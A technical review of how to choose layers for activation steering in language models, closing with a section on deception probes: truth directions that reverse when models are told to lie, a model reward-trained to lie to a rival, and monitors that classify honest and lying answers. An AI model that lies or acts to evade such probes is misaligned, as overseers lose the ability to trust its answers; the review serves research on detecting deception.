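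Steering vectors added at one layer worked, but they were 77 times as long as the natural difference between the two prompts in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. Vectors the same length as the natural difference had little effect. Successful steering can therefore override the rest of the prompt without recreating the state the model would normally be in.

The effect of a small change at one layer can last when later blocks depend on the edited activation. Shih and colleagues trained a model to track a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. When they changed the layer 12 activation at one written state, the model computed the next state from the altered value in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another. Random edits had this effect in about 2% of cases.

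### A linear model of a push

Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, offer a way to calculate how a small push changes as it travels. Let A(l) be the Jacobian of block l, which converts a small change in the block's input into the change in its output. If v(k) is the concept direction at layer k, a small push along it changes the concept score at the final layer L by approximately

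g(k) = v(L) · A(L−1) … A(k+1) A(k) v(k)

per unit of length. Each matrix can shrink the push, strengthen it or turn it. If every block kept 90% of the push along the concept direction, 12% would remain after 20 blocks. If every block strengthened it by 5%, it would be 2.7 times as large. The best layer therefore depends on what all the later blocks do to the push, which a probe at one layer doesn't measure.

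Nettasinghe and Joseph reduced each matrix to 32 dimensions. One was the concept direction, and the others mostly covered the directions into which the blocks tend to carry pushes. They averaged the predicted gains over one set of prompts and compared them with the measured effects of pushes on another set. In GPT-2-large, the predicted and measured rankings of layers had correlations of 0.99 or 1.00 across their tasks, which included sentiment, toxicity and irony. The average correlation was lower in smaller models, about 0.81 in GPT-2-medium and 0.77 in GPT-2.

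No depth was best for every task. The gain rose almost steadily towards the last layer for some tasks, but had a broad plateau in the middle and late layers for others.

The model also shows why steering several layers can be efficient. If the effects add up, the smallest set of pushes that reaches a target is proportional to the gains:

u(k) = target × g(k) / (sum of all squared gains)

Here "smallest" means the lowest sum of the pushes' squared lengths, which the paper calls energy. If four layers have the same gain, each needs a quarter of the push that one layer would need alone, and the total energy is also a quarter. In GPT-2-large, steering the last layer alone often took about ten times as much energy as the calculated schedule. Equal pushes at every layer usually took two to five times as much.

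These results cover only small pushes in one family of older models. The final score is a position along the last layer's concept direction, so the results don't show whether the model's writing would change as intended. The pushes also affected only the last token of a prompt. When people steer generated text, they usually add vectors at many tokens, and attention mixes their effects. The large vectors that Shih and colleagues needed may be outside the range where a linear model is accurate.

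### Choosing how early or late to steer

When a model is steered at an early layer, many later blocks can spread the effect, but they can also weaken it or restore the original information. Steering at a late layer leaves fewer blocks to weaken the effect, but it can change only what those blocks compute. Wang and colleagues tried to capture this trade-off by multiplying, at each layer, the probe accuracy above one threshold by the number of remaining layers above another.

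With both thresholds fitted separately for each model, the formula predicted the best steering layer exactly in Qwen and missed by one layer in Phi-4. In MiniCPM it predicted layer 10, when the best was layer 19. The successes are weak evidence because the formula had two adjustable thresholds for each model. It also has no term for the behaviour one wants to change. It always gives layers near the end of the model a low score, but steering there had strong effects on sentiment in Sadeghi and Becker's sweep and on confidence in the diffusion models.

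The best layer for steering can also depend on the steering strength. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a benchmark in which increasing the strength at later layers kept making the concept more visible in the output, while at earlier layers it made the concept more visible at first and then less visible. Comparing layers at only one strength can therefore favour a layer just because that strength suits it.

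The safest way to choose a steering layer is to steer at each candidate layer and measure the behaviour one wants to change. The difference of means, estimated separately at each layer from the kind of text one will steer, is a good starting direction. Each layer should be tested at several strengths, with a random direction of the same length as a control, and layers should be compared at strengths that have the same side effect on unrelated text. As with probes, the final score should come from prompts not used to choose the layer.

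A steering sweep takes far more compute than a probe sweep because it needs a separate set of generated texts for every layer and strength. Probe accuracy can be used to exclude layers where the concept is barely present, but it can't replace the steering test. The middle layer isn't a safe default either. Billa found that steering two small models at the middle layer had no effect on either, while steering at another layer redirected what both models wrote.

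## Scores that predict where steering will work

A steering sweep takes a lot of compute, so several groups have proposed scores that predict a good layer from the model's activations, with little or no steering. A score is worth using if steering at the layer it predicts works almost as well as steering at the layer a full search would find, and clearly better than steering at a random or fixed layer.

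### What a full search costs

A full search tests every layer at several strengths and measures both the intended effect and side effects. With 32 layers, five strengths and 100 prompts, it requires 16,000 answers. At 100 tokens per answer and 2,000 tokens per second, generating them takes about 13 minutes.

That is affordable for one concept in a small model. Steering several layers together is much more expensive to search, because there are so many possible sets of layers:

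| Layers steered together | Possible sets out of 32 layers | Time at the same speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 13 minutes |
| 2 | 496 | 3.4 hours |
| 3 | 4,960 | 34 hours |
| 5 | 201,376 | 58 days |

These times assume that every layer in a set gets the same strength. A greedy search finds the best single layer, then the best layer to add to it, and so on. Choosing three layers this way takes 93 tests instead of 4,960, but it can miss layers that work well only in combination.

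Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025) score layers in *LayerNavigator* because of this growth in the number of sets. They point out that a single layer is easy to choose by testing on held-out data. The case for a score that takes little compute is therefore strongest when steering several layers, although most of the tests below involve only one.

### Whether the output matrix can already read the answer

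Billa's method, the Linear Accessibility Profile, relies mainly on the logit lens. Its score for a layer is

A(l) = the share of prompts for which the logit lens at layer l ranks the correct next token first

Let C be the model's final normalization followed by its output matrix. If C is roughly linear, then C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d), so adding a steering vector d to a hidden state h raises each word's logit by about that word's entry in C(d). If the entry for "Paris" is 3 and the others are 0, the odds of "Paris" rise about twentyfold. At layers where the lens already decodes the answers, setting d to the difference of means between prompts with different answers should give C(d) a large entry for the target word.

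This argument treats the added vector as if the remaining blocks left it unchanged, which is more plausible near the end of the model.

Billa also trains a small neural network at each layer to adjust the activation before the output matrix reads it. Comparing this nonlinear probe with the lens gives three regimes:

| Nonlinear probe | Logit lens | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | The model hasn't represented the concept yet, so no steering works |
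| Accurate | Inaccurate | The concept is present, but steering with the difference of means fails |
| Accurate | Accurate | Steering with the difference of means works |

Arithmetic prompts such as "2 + 5 = " in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers numbered from 0, show the change from the second regime to the third:

| Layer | Nonlinear probe | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.880 | 0.000 |
| 20 | 0.898 | 0.004 |
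| 21 | 0.874 | 0.264 |
| 22 | 0.904 | 0.545 |
| 23 | 0.886 | 0.686 |
| 24 | 0.880 | 0.643 |
| 25 | 0.850 | 0.573 |

The probe's accuracy hardly changes across these layers, while the lens's accuracy rises from zero to more than two thirds. Billa then steered the model towards "9" on prompts with other answers. Steering worked best at layer 23, where the lens was also most accurate.

Billa compared the score with a search over all 26 layers for five families of prompts. In four families, steering at the layer with the most accurate lens produced at least 99.7% of the largest effect found at any layer. For geography prompts, such as "Paris is the capital of", the lens was most accurate at the last layer, but steering there had only 0.1% of the effect it had at layer 22, the best layer. Billa then repeated the comparison without the last layer, because the lens often behaves oddly there, and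 the layer with the most accurate lens was the best one for geography too.

The table shows this second comparison. Each number is the increase in the target word's probability at the layer that the method chose.

| Family | Full search | Logit lens, last layer excluded | Always layer 24 | Most accurate trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word transform | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | — |
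| Analogy | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | — |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Always steering at layer 24, the second-to-last, worked almost as well as using the score to choose a layer. It gave at least 92% of the largest effect in four families and 79% in geography. Much of the score's success may come from selecting late layers in a task where late layers work. Across all layers and families, lens accuracy and steering effect correlated at 0.78, but this fell to 0.51 after Billa controlled for depth. Two of the matches also rest on very few examples, since the steering vectors came from only four prompts with the target answer for word transforms and three for analogies.

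### Why a trained probe did worse

The logistic probe in the last column of the table exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer, even though steering at the early layers did nothing. Billa's explanation is that a probe with 2,304 inputs can almost always find some way to separate two groups, whether or not the output matrix can use that separation.

But 93% is less impressive than it sounds because the groups were very unequal. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer, "November". If the probe's task was to separate these from the rest, a probe that always answered "not November" would be right 98% of the time. AUROC would have been a fairer measure, and it might have distinguished the layers better.

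Even so, for sequences, the most accurate probe's layer gave only about 1% of the largest steering effect.

The tuned lens, a more accurate decoder, didn't help either. It identified the best layer only for geography. Steering at the layer it picked for analogies gave 8% of the largest effect, and steering at the layer it picked for arithmetic slightly lowered the target's probability. Its translators can decode an answer several layers before the output matrix can, but a steering vector added at those layers does not pass through the translators.

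### Which concepts can be steered

Billa also used the lens to predict whether a concept can be steered at all. In five models, across 24 concepts with two possible answers, such as Europe or Asia, a concept's highest lens accuracy at any layer correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that the lens couldn't read at any layer and that steering couldn't change. Among concepts with a lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, but at least 0.84 in three other models.

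For even and odd numbers, the lens reached an accuracy of 0.27 in Gemma, but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.006. Passing the steering vector through the output matrix reveals the problem, because "odd" ranked around 15,000th among the words the vector promoted. This check takes a single matrix multiplication.

The score needs one correct next token, so it doesn't directly apply to properties of a whole answer, such as honesty or politeness. Billa suggests scoring the first token of a longer answer or averaging over several tokens, but hasn't tested either method systematically. In a demonstration on refusal, Billa replaced lens accuracy with the separation between harmful and harmless prompts. This separation had a correlation of 0.945 with the steering effect over eight layers of a small Llama model.

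The regimes also don't hold for every kind of steering vector. Nadaf's task vectors worked best many layers before the lens could decode the answers.

### Separation plus agreement

LayerNavigator doesn't need a target word. It uses pairs of examples, one with the behaviour and one without, and reuses the activations already collected to build the steering vector. Let δᵢ be the difference between the two activations in pair i, and let v be the average of these differences. The score is

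S(l) = D(l) + C(l)

*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) describes D as the variance between the classes along v divided by the total variance along v. D is high when the behaviour is easy to detect along v. C is the average cosine between v and each δᵢ, which is high when the pairs agree on the direction.

Adding D and C gives more influence to whichever varies more between layers. If D ranges from 0.95 to 0.97 and C from 0.3 to 0.6, C almost entirely determines the ranking. Neither term measures what later blocks do to an added vector, so the score can't identify a layer where the behaviour is easy to detect but steering comes too late.

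### The spread of the differences

Nguyen and colleagues argue that LayerNavigator doesn't account for how widely the differences δᵢ are scattered, including how much their lengths vary. Their method, TopoSteer, treats each δᵢ as a point and measures the length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of straight lines connecting all the points. It selects the layers with the longest trees.

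The two scores can give conflicting results. For example, suppose two layers each have four pairs of activations, and the negative activation in each pair is the positive one multiplied by −1. Each difference is then twice the positive activation. Suppose also that the average difference is (2,0) at both layers.

| | Tight layer | Scattered layer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive examples | (1.25, 0), (0.75, 0), (1, 0.25), (1, −0.25) | (1.75, 0), (0.25, 0), (1, 0.75), (1, −0.75) |
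| Differences | (2.5, 0), (1.5, 0), (2, 0.5), (2, −0.5) | (3.5, 0), (0.5, 0), (2, 1.5), (2, −1.5) |
| D | 0.970 | 0.780 |
| C | 0.985 | 0.900 |
| LayerNavigator score | 1.955 | 1.680 |
| Tree length | 2.12 | 6.36 |

LayerNavigator selects the tight layer, and TopoSteer selects the scattered one. In the actual method, Nguyen and colleagues first scale each coordinate to a variance of 1 so that layers with larger activations don't automatically get longer trees. In this example, scaling changes the tree lengths to 6.7 and 8.9, so the scattered layer still ranks first, but by much less.

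Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the class means and the scaling stay fixed while the scatter grows, the tree gets longer and D falls. Tree length and D can therefore rank layers in opposite orders. The proof doesn't show that the layer with the longer tree is better for steering, so the case for the score rests on experiments. One might expect a longer tree to mark a worse layer, since an average represents widely scattered differences less well. A few outlying pairs can also lengthen the tree, so TopoSteer reports the longest line's share of the total length.

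### LayerNavigator and TopoSteer against a random layer

Nguyen and colleagues tested the scores on six persona tasks with Yes or No questions. For each task, they built vectors from about 700 pairs and tested them on 100 further examples. The table shows the average probability, in percent, that the model assigns to the answer that fits the persona after one layer is steered. "D only" drops LayerNavigator's agreement term. In the last column, every difference is scaled to length 1 before the tree is measured.

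| Model | Unsteered | Random layer | D only | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
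| Average | 75.3 | 76.6 | 76.5 | 77.7 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

In Llama-8B, steering at a random layer raised the probability by 2.4 points, while steering at the LayerNavigator layer raised it by 3.6 and at the TopoSteer layer by 5.8. In Qwen-7B, no method raised it by even one point, so its results are little help in judging which score is better. Choosing a layer by D alone did no better on average than choosing at random, so LayerNavigator's advantage seems to come from the agreement term.

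The high average in the last column comes from Qwen-3B. Without that model, the averages for LayerNavigator and the two versions of TopoSteer are within 0.3 points of each other, and all three beat a random layer by 1.2 to 1.5 points. The table has no error bars, and the test uses only 600 examples per model, so differences this small are weak evidence for any one score.

Nguyen and colleagues report that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons across five models, each with one, two or three steered layers. That count uses the better of TopoSteer's two versions in each comparison. The standard version alone won seven, tied one and lost seven.

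Adding layers could also make steering worse than no steering. With two layers in Qwen-3B, standard TopoSteer lowered the probability from 64.3% without steering to 60.9%, while the unit-length version raised it to 77.6%. Nguyen and colleagues also tried choosing layers one at a time and recomputing the vectors and scores after each addition, but this didn't consistently help.

The unit-length version's success in Qwen-3B may reflect the test format. For conscientiousness with three layers, it selected layers 33 to 35, the last three in the model. Few blocks remain after those layers to combine the vector with the question, so part of the gain could come from correcting the model's general bias toward Yes or No. Scoring questions where Yes fits the persona separately from those where No does would help check this.

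### Using agreement to shorten the search

A score can also narrow down which layers to test. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, measured how well the differences agree at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer:

alignment(l) = the average cosine between δᵢ and δⱼ over all pairs of differences

Alignment is closely related to LayerNavigator's C. If there are many differences and each has length 1, their average has a length of about √alignment, and C, their average cosine with that average, has the same value. An alignment of 0.25 then corresponds to a C of about 0.5, and the two measures rank layers in the same order.

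Robertson and colleagues searched over layers and nine steering strengths at once. Each trial steered one layer at one strength, and a language model gave the answers a combined score from 0 to 100 for how well they expressed the concept and how coherent they were. Later trials concentrated on settings similar to those that had scored well. The search was limited to 50 trials, about 7% of the 720 combinations of layer and strength in an 80-layer model.

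For 20 concepts in three models, searching all layers took an average of 13.7 trials to reach 95% of the best score found in that run. Limiting the search to the 15 layers with the highest alignment reduced the average to 8.2 trials and changed the final score by only 0.16 points on average.

The saving is smaller in practice than these figures suggest. Researchers can't tell that a search has reached 95% of its best score until it has run past that point, so they save compute only if they set a smaller budget in advance. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the alignment score, because searching fewer layers is faster no matter how they are chosen. Searching 15 layers from the middle of the model would be a useful control.

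The restriction noticeably hurt steering in 8 of the 60 concept-model combinations, by 10.8 points in the worst case. This happened mainly when alignment varied across layers differently at the end of the prompt than during the answer. One can compare the two patterns before steering and search more layers if they differ.

Robertson and colleagues also used agreement to predict how hard a concept would be to steer. They built each vector from five pairs of instructions, each applied to 100 questions. They define granularity as the average cosine between differences from the same question, divided by the average cosine overall. If these averages are 0.8 and 0.4, granularity is 2, and the concept's direction depends heavily on the question. Concepts with higher granularity tended to have lower best scores (correlation −0.46) and take more trials to search. A single vector for such a concept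 is a compromise between questions, and choosing a different layer may not fix that.

The project page for *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* lists 29,254 steering evaluations. They cover 20 concepts, three models and three ways of building the vector, with about 160 evaluations for each combination.

### Two scores that favour opposite layers

Alignment and the unit-length version of TopoSteer tend to rank layers in opposite orders. When the differences are scaled to length 1, the average squared distance between two of them is 2 × (1 − alignment). Lower alignment therefore means the differences are farther apart, which usually makes the tree longer, so unit-length TopoSteer tends to select the layers where examples agree least. Robertson and colleagues instead search the layers where examples agree most.

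Robertson and colleagues compute alignment before the model answers, whereas Nguyen and colleagues read the activations after adding a Yes or No answer to the question. Yes is the answer that fits the persona in half of Nguyen and colleagues' pairs, so the difference between the two activations in a pair contains Yes minus No in that half and No minus Yes in the other. These opposite components cancel in the average that becomes the steering vector, but they lower the agreement between pairs for reasons unrelated to the persona.

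The studies also differ in coordinate scaling and in the outcomes they measure. Robertson and colleagues' results are more relevant to open-ended answers because they are based on ratings of generated text instead of the probability of Yes or No. Nobody has compared the two scores on the same vectors and tasks.

### Rules that select several layers

Some methods steer every layer that passes a test, which avoids choosing the number of layers in advance. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses each layer's steering vector as a classifier and steers the layers where its F1 score exceeds 0.7. This threshold is low, because a classifier that labels everything positive has an F1 of 0.67 when there are equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The method also calculates F1 on the same examples that produced the vector, which inflates the score.

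*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) gives a rule for choosing the layers at which to steer a model towards another language. At each layer, it measures how much the languages' vectors share a common direction and how distinct the languages remain. It selects layers where the two measures balance, because the steering vector should change the language but keep the meaning. The common practice is instead to steer late layers, where language-specific features are strongest.

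*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) uses the model's attention to choose which layers to steer. Half of the prompts begin with an instruction that evokes the concept, such as an instruction to speak as someone who is afraid of marriage. The method then steers the layers where attention from later tokens to the instruction is significantly higher than chance, according to a permutation test.

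The full method steered about 95% of 512 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with less than 50% for earlier methods. Besides choosing layers, it changes which tokens the vectors come from and how much weight each example gets. Choosing a better token at each block raised the success rate from 49.3% to 78.2% on its own, so at most 17 of the 46 points gained could come from choosing layers.

### Curvature

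In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) study how sensitive the model's behaviour is to small changes in the steering vector. Their loss is the negative log-probability of a word that begins the desired answer, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to the vector. Its eigenvalues measure the loss's curvature in different directions.

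If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, moving 0.1 along the first adds ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 to the loss, while moving 0.1 along the second adds only 0.005. Azizi and colleagues call high-curvature directions sharp and low-curvature directions flat. They argue that steering along a sharp direction changes behaviour erratically from prompt to prompt.

One way to choose a layer is to estimate the curvature at each layer, which takes about 40 seconds per layer on one GPU, and keep only the low-curvature part of the difference of means. The next step is to steer with that part on a small validation set and choose the layer where it least often pushes the model the wrong way. This method still requires a steering test, though a shorter one.

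Steering counts as wrong if the steered model gives the undesired word a higher probability than the desired one. This measure doesn't subtract the unsteered model's preference between the two words, which may explain why steering with random vectors was wrong 60 to 86% of the time in most conditions. Layers can still be compared fairly on the same model and prompts, because the unsteered preference is the same. However, Azizi and colleagues tested four tasks on three models, with only three layers for each task and model, so it is unclear how close the method comes to a full search of the layers.

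The study also shows that a layer can look unsuitable because of a small part of the vector. At layer 13 of Mistral-7B, the difference-of-means vector gave a positive-sentiment score of 0.67, and removing its sharp part raised the score to 0.97. The sharp part was typically only 1 to 5% of a vector's squared length, so removing it hardly changed the direction. Before rejecting a layer, it may be worth trying another vector there.

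### A different layer for each prompt

All the methods so far use the same layers for every prompt. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) found that the best layer varied between prompts for the same behaviour. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at each layer with seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each layer, they measured the slope of the log-probability difference between the desired and undesired answers against steering strength. A steeper slope means the vector has a stronger and more controllable effect.

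On average, a prompt's best layer was 3.8 layers from the best fixed layer in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. Using each prompt's own best layer increased the slope by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. These increases are upper limits, because they require knowing each prompt's best layer in advance. Some increase would appear even if the differences between layers were random, because the best of 32 or 40 layers can't be worse than the fixed one.

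The best layer to steer can be predicted, at least in part, from the prompt. Gadgil and colleagues convert each prompt into a vector with an existing text encoder and train a small neural network to choose the layer from that vector. Steering at the predicted layer worked better than steering at the fixed layer on held-out prompts, including kinds of prompt that were not in the training data.

Training the predictor requires finding the best layer for every training prompt. With 400 prompts, 32 layers and six nonzero strengths, plus one unsteered pass per prompt, this takes 77,200 passes through the model. The prompts are multiple-choice questions, so each pass scores only two answers. For open-ended behaviour, the model would have to generate and rate a text each time. A fixed layer can be chosen from far fewer prompts because only the average effect across prompts matters, although Gadgil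 and colleagues say that choosing one needs the same sweep.

Nguyen and colleagues compared TopoSteer with a later method by Nelwan and Wicaksono that learns from steering tests and then selects several layers for each prompt. The later method averaged 81.3% on the persona tasks, against 78.9% for TopoSteer, and did better in four of the five models, though its text was slightly less fluent. Its complete evaluation of six tasks took 15.9 minutes, against 8.4 for TopoSteer, so skipping the steering tests saves too little time to justify a lower score unless one has many behaviours to steer.

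### Whether the chosen layer survives rewording

A score should select a similar layer when its examples are reworded without changing their meaning. *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Le and Le, 2026) tested this for LayerNavigator on six personas in models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. Rewording the examples changed the selected layer's index by up to 17.

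A move that large isn't always harmful, because the layers may have had nearly equal scores. Le and Le also chose their edits to make steering fail, so ordinary rewording would probably have a smaller effect. But when they built new vectors from the edited examples, LayerNavigator's scores consistently failed to identify the layer where those vectors worked best.

Before relying on a layer chosen by its score, one can recompute the score on random halves of the examples and on paraphrases. If the best-scoring layer changes, the layers that scored best are good candidates for a short steering test.

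### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | Cost | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | Held-out prompts and a way to rate answers | Steering at every layer and strength | The standard for the other methods |
| Logit-lens accuracy (Billa) | Prompts with a single correct next token | One pass per prompt plus about 10%, or roughly 30 times less than steering at 32 layers | Layer choice for five prompt families in Gemma-2-2B |
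| LayerNavigator (Sun and colleagues) | Paired examples | Almost nothing beyond building the vectors | Six persona tasks in five models, in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues |
| TopoSteer (Nguyen and colleagues) | Paired examples | Distances between all the differences at each layer | The same six tasks and five models |
| Search limited by alignment (Robertson and colleagues) | Paired examples and a way to rate answers | Up to 50 steering trials per concept | 20 concepts in three models |
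| Attention to an instruction (Davarmanesh and colleagues) | Prompts with and without the instruction | Recording attention and running a permutation test | 512 concepts, together with two other changes |
| Curvature (Azizi and colleagues) | Words that begin the desired answer, and a small validation set | About 40 seconds per layer, plus a short steering test | Four tasks in three models, at three layers each |
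| A layer for each prompt (Gadgil and colleagues) | Training prompts with desired and undesired answers | A full layer sweep for every training prompt | 13 datasets in two models |

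## When the choice of layer changes a safety conclusion

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model that gave a false answer internally represented the right one. A truth probe trained on honest answers may rank true statements above false ones in the middle layers, but below them near the end. An auditor who tests only a middle layer will conclude that the model represented the right answer, while one who tests only a late layer may conclude that it didn't. Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of layer has a small average effect on deception probes, but the effect can still be large in individual cases like this one.

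### Truth directions that reverse under instructions to lie

Yang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether simple factual statements were true or false. The system prompt either asked for an ordinary helpful answer or told the model to lie, in one of 156 wordings. They compared the truth directions under the two kinds of prompt at each layer, using only the trials in which the model followed the prompt.

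The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers. The cosine between them began to fall at about layer 9 of 32, and by the later layers they were close to opposite. From an early layer to a late one, the cosine fell by 1.45 on average. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the late cosine averaged −0.45 or lower, which corresponds to an angle of at least 117 degrees.

They repeated the measurement on three other tasks. In the spatial task, Alice and Bob face each other across a table, and the model is asked whether an object is on the left or right from one person's point of view. They computed the p-values by shuffling the labels.

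| Task | Conditions compared | Average drop in cosine | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | Ordinary prompt and instruction to lie | 1.45 | Below 0.0001 |
| Spatial perspective | Alice's view and Bob's view | 1.40 | Below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | Ordinary prompt and instruction to agree with a user who is wrong | 1.16 | 0.63 |
| Hallucination | Facts the model usually gets right and facts it usually gets wrong | 0.88 | 0.0003 |

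Yang and colleagues conclude that the direction reverses in the first three tasks but not in hallucination, where the model isn't told to change its answer. Of those three, sycophancy has the weakest evidence. The pattern held across many prompt wordings, but shuffled labels produced a drop at least as large 63% of the time. The user's opinion is also always wrong, so true statements come with the word "False" and false statements with "True", and those words may cause part of the reversal.

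The direction also changed for hallucination, since the drop in cosine was larger than chance would predict. But a drop of 0.88 could take two parallel directions to roughly a right angle without reversing them. True and false statements were also harder to separate when the model didn't know the facts, which makes the cosine harder to interpret.

The spatial result matters for safety because the task involves no lying. A reversal can occur whenever a model has to convert one answer into another, so a reversal alone isn't a sign of deception.

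### Whether the truth turned or the answer outweighed it

The model may have reversed its representation of truth. But the measurements would be the same if the truth feature stayed the same and later blocks added a second feature for the answer the model is about to give. The two features match when the model is honest and differ when it lies.

Put the truth feature along (1,0) and the answer feature along (0,1), and let a be the strength of the answer feature relative to the truth feature. The difference of means is (1, a) under honest prompts and (1, −a) under lying prompts, so the cosine between them is

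(1 − a²) / (1 + a²)

The table shows what happens as the answer feature grows with depth when the noise in each coordinate has variance 1. The last two columns give the AUROC for telling true statements from false ones when the model is lying.

| a | Cosine, honest and lying | Probe from honest prompts | Probe from both kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
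| 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 2 | −0.60 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| 3 | −0.80 | 0.04 | 0.76 |

The probe in the last column uses equal numbers of honest and lying prompts, so the answer parts cancel in the average and leave (1,0). An answer feature 1.6 times as strong as the truth feature is enough to produce a cosine of −0.45.

We can therefore distinguish the two accounts by training a probe on both honest and lying prompts. If a single truth direction had reversed, any linear probe that ranked honest trials correctly would rank lying trials backwards, whereas if the truth feature persists, one probe can rank both correctly.

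In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) ran this kind of test in a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report that bit to an ally and the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered falsely on every rival trial. At the final layer, a truth probe trained only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, while a probe trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000. Ally-trained probes at earlier layers also reached 1.000.

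On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer always match, so a probe trained on those trials could learn to track either one. On rival trials they are always opposites, so a probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to 1. The probe that scored 0.006 for the truth therefore scored 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

The truth feature persisted in this game, but the comparison has limits. The probe trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, and it needed labelled lies, which a monitor may not have. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may have detected a copy of the prompt rather than something the model computed. When another Gemma model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, but that model lied on only some of the rival trials. Training a probe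 on Yang and colleagues' honest and lying prompts together would show whether the truth feature persists there too.

### What patching shows about the cause

To find what causes the lie, Yang and colleagues replaced the output of one attention head at a time in honest runs with that head's average output from lying runs. Most heads had almost no effect, and the few with a large effect were mainly in layers 13 to 15. They then patched the highest-ranked heads together, up to 30 at a time, and measured how far the answer moved towards a lie and how far the truth direction turned. Both rose together, while patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect on either.

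They take this as evidence of a common cause. The same heads influence both the answer and the direction, but this doesn't show that turning the direction makes the model lie. The heads at layers 13 to 15 also can't explain the start of the turn, because the cosine starts to fall around layer 9.

If the averages cover both true and false statements, the patched outputs contain no information about whether the current statement is true. The heads would then carry the instruction to lie, and later blocks would compute the false answer. A more direct test would leave the heads unpatched, set the activation's component along the late truth direction to its value from the honest run, and check whether the model tells the truth.

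### Following one input through the layers

A monitor must classify prompts individually, but a difference of means describes only a group of prompts. Yang and colleagues therefore projected each prompt's activations at every layer onto three directions, which contrast true with false statements, honest with lying instructions, and successful with failed lies. In a 32-layer model, this gives about 96 numbers that describe a prompt's path through the layers.

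The paths started close together and separated around layer 9, where the cosine also began to fall. When the model was told to lie but answered truthfully, its path along the instruction direction stayed close to that of the successful lies, while its path along the success direction stayed close to that of the honest answers. An alarm based only on the instruction direction would go off in these cases, even though the model told the truth.

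A logistic classifier used these paths to sort trials into honest answers, successful lies and failed lies. It was 90% accurate on new statements and 77% accurate on prompt wordings it hadn't seen. Yang and colleagues also tested role-play without any instruction to lie, such as playing a car salesperson who is asked about a rigged emissions test. A classifier trained and tested on role-play was 82% accurate. Accuracy was 68% when the classifier was trained on explicit lies and tested on role-play, and 76% when it was trained on role-play and tested on explicit lies.

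A classifier that recognised only the type of prompt, and guessed whether the answer was a lie, would score about 67%. That is a stricter baseline than the 33% expected from guessing among three equally common classes. The 90% result can't be explained this way, but the 68% result might be. We would also need the accuracy of the same classifier at its best single layer to show that the path through the layers adds anything.

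### One kind of lie gets easier to detect with depth, another reverses

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared probes at 20% and 66% of the depth of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They trained the probes on labelled examples from an existing benchmark plus 1,000 from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They then tested them on four other kinds of lie. These are the AUROCs for logistic regression:

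| Test set | What the model lies about | 20% depth | 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | Itself, such as whether it is a human | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Gender Secret | Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | Multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 |

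The average over the four sets hardly changes, from 0.485 to 0.46, even though the value falls by 0.33 on one set and rises by 0.16 on another.

The deeper layer still has signal, because a probe with no signal would score 0.5 rather than 0.31. Flipping the probe's sign turns the 0.31 into 0.69, which is better than the 0.64 at the shallower layer. A new probe trained and tested on this dataset also improved with depth, from 0.75 to 0.82. Its scores aren't directly comparable because it used a follow-up question instead of the original response, but they don't suggest that the information disappears.

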